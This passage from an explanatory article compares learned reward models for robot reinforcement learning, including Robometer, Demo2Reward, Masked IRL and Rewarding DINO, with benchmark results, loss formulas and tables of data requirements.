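- a better and a worse attempt at the same task, such as a success and a failure
- two videos of different tasks, only one of which matches the instruction
- a demonstration and an altered copy in which part of the video runs backwards

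None of these requires a progress score for the failed attempt. After training, the model can score a single video, estimating progress and the probability of success for each frame.

For the main test, Liang and colleagues recorded several hundred new trajectories at three universities, some with robots that were not in the training data. They checked whether each model ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task in the right order. They measured this with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so random ranking gives about 0. The table includes VLAC, an earlier model that estimates the change in progress between two images.

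| Model | Training trajectories | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| VLAC, 8 billion weights | 300,000 | 0.08 |
| RoboReward, 8 billion weights | 45,000 | 0.47 |
| RoboReward, 4 billion weights | 45,000 | 0.50 |
| Robometer, on RoboReward's data | 45,000 | 0.55 |
| Robometer, on its full dataset | 1 million | 0.64 |

Training on about 23 times as much data raised Robometer's score from 0.55 to 0.64. If there were no ties, the share of correctly ordered pairs would have risen from about 78% to 82%. The gain is useful but modest, and it can't be attributed to size alone because the larger dataset also contained different robots and more failures. VLAC's low score with 300,000 trajectories also suggests that performance depends on more than dataset size.

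Comparisons and failed attempts mattered more. Robometer scored 0.31 with only progress labels from successful demonstrations. Adding comparisons raised this to 0.54, and adding failed attempts raised it to 0.64. Extra negative trajectories helped GRACE much less on BabyAI, but those came from a random agent, and near misses are probably more useful for learning where success begins.

Better rankings also led to better training on a real robot. A pretrained policy moved a bowl from a dish rack to the table in 20% of attempts. After about 40 minutes of practice, it succeeded in 85% with Robometer's rewards and 55% with RoboReward's.

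Robometer estimates progress from only eight frames at a time, which Liang and colleagues note limits its memory of important events in long tasks. A reward program can store such an event in a variable if the program can detect it. Robometer also cannot detect contact forces or whether a grip is secure until the result is visible.

### Tuning an instruction with three demonstrations

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) describes Demo2Reward, a method that learns from a few demonstrations by changing only the instruction given to a pretrained vision-language model, not its weights. The model receives five frames from an attempt and should output 1 if the task is complete and 0 if it isn't. With an ordinary task description, it often outputs 1 too early, for example when the robot has picked up a can but not yet put it in place.

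The method resembles GRACE's search, with English sentences in place of Python:

1. Cut each demonstration into clips that start at the beginning and end at successive steps. A person labels each step according to whether the task is complete.
2. Ask the model to judge the clips using the current instruction.
3. Show a second vision-language model the instruction, its error rates, a labelled demonstration and five misjudged clips, and ask for a better instruction.
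4. Keep the new instruction if it scores higher, and repeat for 100 steps.

The score puts most of the weight on avoiding false successes:

score = share of unfinished clips judged unfinished + 0.01 × share of finished clips judged finished

The table below shows the results on a simulated task of moving a can, with three demonstrations. The last row shows what an instruction would score if it made the model always answer 0.

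| Instruction | Unfinished clips judged finished | Finished clips judged finished | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary task description | 26.1% | 100% | 0.749 |
| After tuning | 0% | 68.8% | 1.007 |
| Always answers 0 | 0% | 0% | 1.000 |

The useless instruction scores almost as high as the tuned one, and searches that reach it rarely go on to find a better one, so Gumbsch and colleagues run the search ten times and keep the best result. Tuning removed all false successes on the demonstrations, but the model often missed real successes. On a task with a square nut, it recognised only 6.7% of the clips that showed the task finished. These figures come from the same demonstrations that guided the search, so the error rates on new attempts may be higher.

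The tuned instructions still trained better agents, raising success rates by up to 40% on four simulated tasks. On a real robot putting a lid on a pot, ten demonstrations gave a reward that worked about as well as a handwritten check of the gripper's position. The agents also learned directly from demonstrations, which may have made missed successes less harmful.

Demo2Reward needs a starting instruction and success labels. Gumbsch and colleagues warn that it may fit the demonstrations too closely and fail if the visual conditions change.

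A person can read the tuned instruction, but it reveals less than a program would, because its effect also depends on the vision-language model's weights, which nobody can read. One instruction for closing a box with its lid also requires the box to be off the table, which is not part of the task. Agents trained with it reached success rates similar to those of agents trained with other instructions for the task. If a line of Python had set the same requirement, no agent could have earned the reward by closing the box on the table.

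### Telling a network what to ignore

*Masked IRL*, presented at the ICRA robotics conference in 2026, uses a language model to reduce the data a neural reward function needs. Suppose a robot should keep a cup away from a laptop, but it also holds the cup high in every demonstration. A network could learn to reward height. In Masked IRL, a language model reads the instruction and marks which parts of the state matter, such as the distance between the cup and the laptop. The network is then trained to give the same reward when only the other parts change.

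The method needed up to 4.7 times less data than earlier methods that also learned from language. A program can ignore a feature by leaving it out of the code, and the mask gives a network a similar advantage. But the mask depends on the language model's judgement. If the model left out a feature the owner cared about, the network would learn to ignore that feature too.

### How much of the saving comes from pretraining

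Demo2Reward used three demonstrations on its simulated tasks, which shows that a reward can be learned from a few demonstrations without code. GRACE used eight on BabyAI, but the tasks were different, so the two numbers are not a fair comparison of efficiency. Both methods rely on a model already trained on a large amount of other data.

Liang and colleagues' experiments show how much this earlier training can matter. They replaced Robometer's vision-language model with a 500-million-weight network and trained it on the same million trajectories. Its Kendall's tau was 0.01, no better than random ranking. The new network still used pretrained encoders for images and text, so the comparison does not remove all pretraining, and its smaller size may also have lowered the score.

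A second experiment tested whether earlier training on rewards helps. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned models on RoboFAC, a collection of 11,000 successful and failed robot trajectories. The original Qwen3-VL reached a Kendall's tau of at most 0.10, while Robometer scored 0.44 without any RoboFAC data and 0.80 after fine-tuning.

Pretraining alone is not enough, though, since GAIL's reward model on BabyAI was also pretrained and did worse than GRACE. GAIL adjusted the model's weights, whereas Demo2Reward chooses a few sentences of instructions and GRACE chooses a program. For Demo2Reward and GRACE, the demonstrations only have to select a short text that is already likely under a pretrained model, so the argument about likely programs also applies to instructions. That argument suggests that Demo2Reward, like GRACE, might gain little from thousands of demonstrations.

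This would explain GRACE's small data needs without attributing them entirely to Python. To measure the code's contribution, researchers could give the same vision-language model the same eight demonstrations, have it either write a program or tune an instruction, and test both on new mazes. None of these papers includes that comparison.

### Using programs to label data for a network

Code can also label large datasets for training neural reward models. *Rewarding DINO* (Krack, Jülg and colleagues, 2026) trained a network on rewards that handwritten functions had already calculated from the exact positions of the robot and objects in a simulator. The network has to predict the same ordering of states from two camera images and a short description of the goal.

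Krack and colleagues collected 770 trajectories from 24 tasks. Some came from expert policies and some from random behaviour, so the network also saw states that no expert would visit. Pretrained networks turn the images and the text into lists of numbers, and only a small network on top of them learns. For two states with predicted scores s₀ and s₁, it reduces

loss = log( 1 + exp( −y(s₀ − s₁) / 2 ) )

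where y is 1 if the program gives the first state the higher reward and −1 if it gives the second. If the first state should score higher, a lead of 2 points gives a loss of 0.31, while trailing by 2 points gives 1.31. The size of the program's rewards doesn't matter, so tasks with different scales can share one network. The 169,018 recorded steps provide more than 900 million pairs.

On new recordings of the training tasks, the network ordered 93% of pairs correctly. For closing a drawer, it ordered only 51% correctly, having been trained on opening one but not closing one. Krack and colleagues attribute this to the handwritten reward for closing the drawer, which is almost always 0 during random behaviour, while the network predicts gradual changes. On expert trajectories alone, Kendall's tau fell less, from 0.94 to 0.72.

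They also trained agents on eight of the familiar tasks, using the network's score as the potential in potential-based shaping. The agents also received a reward for success, so the network only had to guide them towards it. Most tasks required either this guidance or the full handwritten reward. No agent learned the assembly task with any reward.

A program learned from a few demonstrations could replace the handwritten program that supplies the labels. GRACE would need named objects only in the simulator, and a network trained on these labels could then score camera images from a real robot. Krack and colleagues did not test this, and they leave larger datasets to future work. The network would probably also copy the program's mistakes, so someone should check the program before using it to label millions of images.

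### Data, inputs and outputs compared

According to *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, reward models are hard to compare because their inputs, outputs and tests differ. The demonstration counts below therefore do not rank the systems by efficiency. RoboReward and Robometer are trained once on a large dataset and can then score a new task from its instruction, while GRACE and Demo2Reward start with a few demonstrations of each task.

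| System | Data for learning the reward | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | Up to 8 demonstrations per BabyAI level, 8 to 12 per phone task, plus negative trajectories | Grid codes, screen text or a list of numbers | A number for each state, from a Python program |
| RoboReward | 45,072 scored videos | Video and instruction | A score from 1 to 5 for the attempt |
| Robometer | About 1 million trajectories | Video frames and instruction | Progress and probability of success for each frame |
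| Demo2Reward | 3 labelled demonstrations in simulation, 10 on a real robot | Five video frames and a tuned instruction | 0 or 1 for the attempt |
| Masked IRL | Demonstrations with instructions | State features and instruction | A number from a neural reward |
| Rewarding DINO | 770 trajectories labelled by reward programs | Two images and a description of the goal | A number whose order matters, but not its scale |
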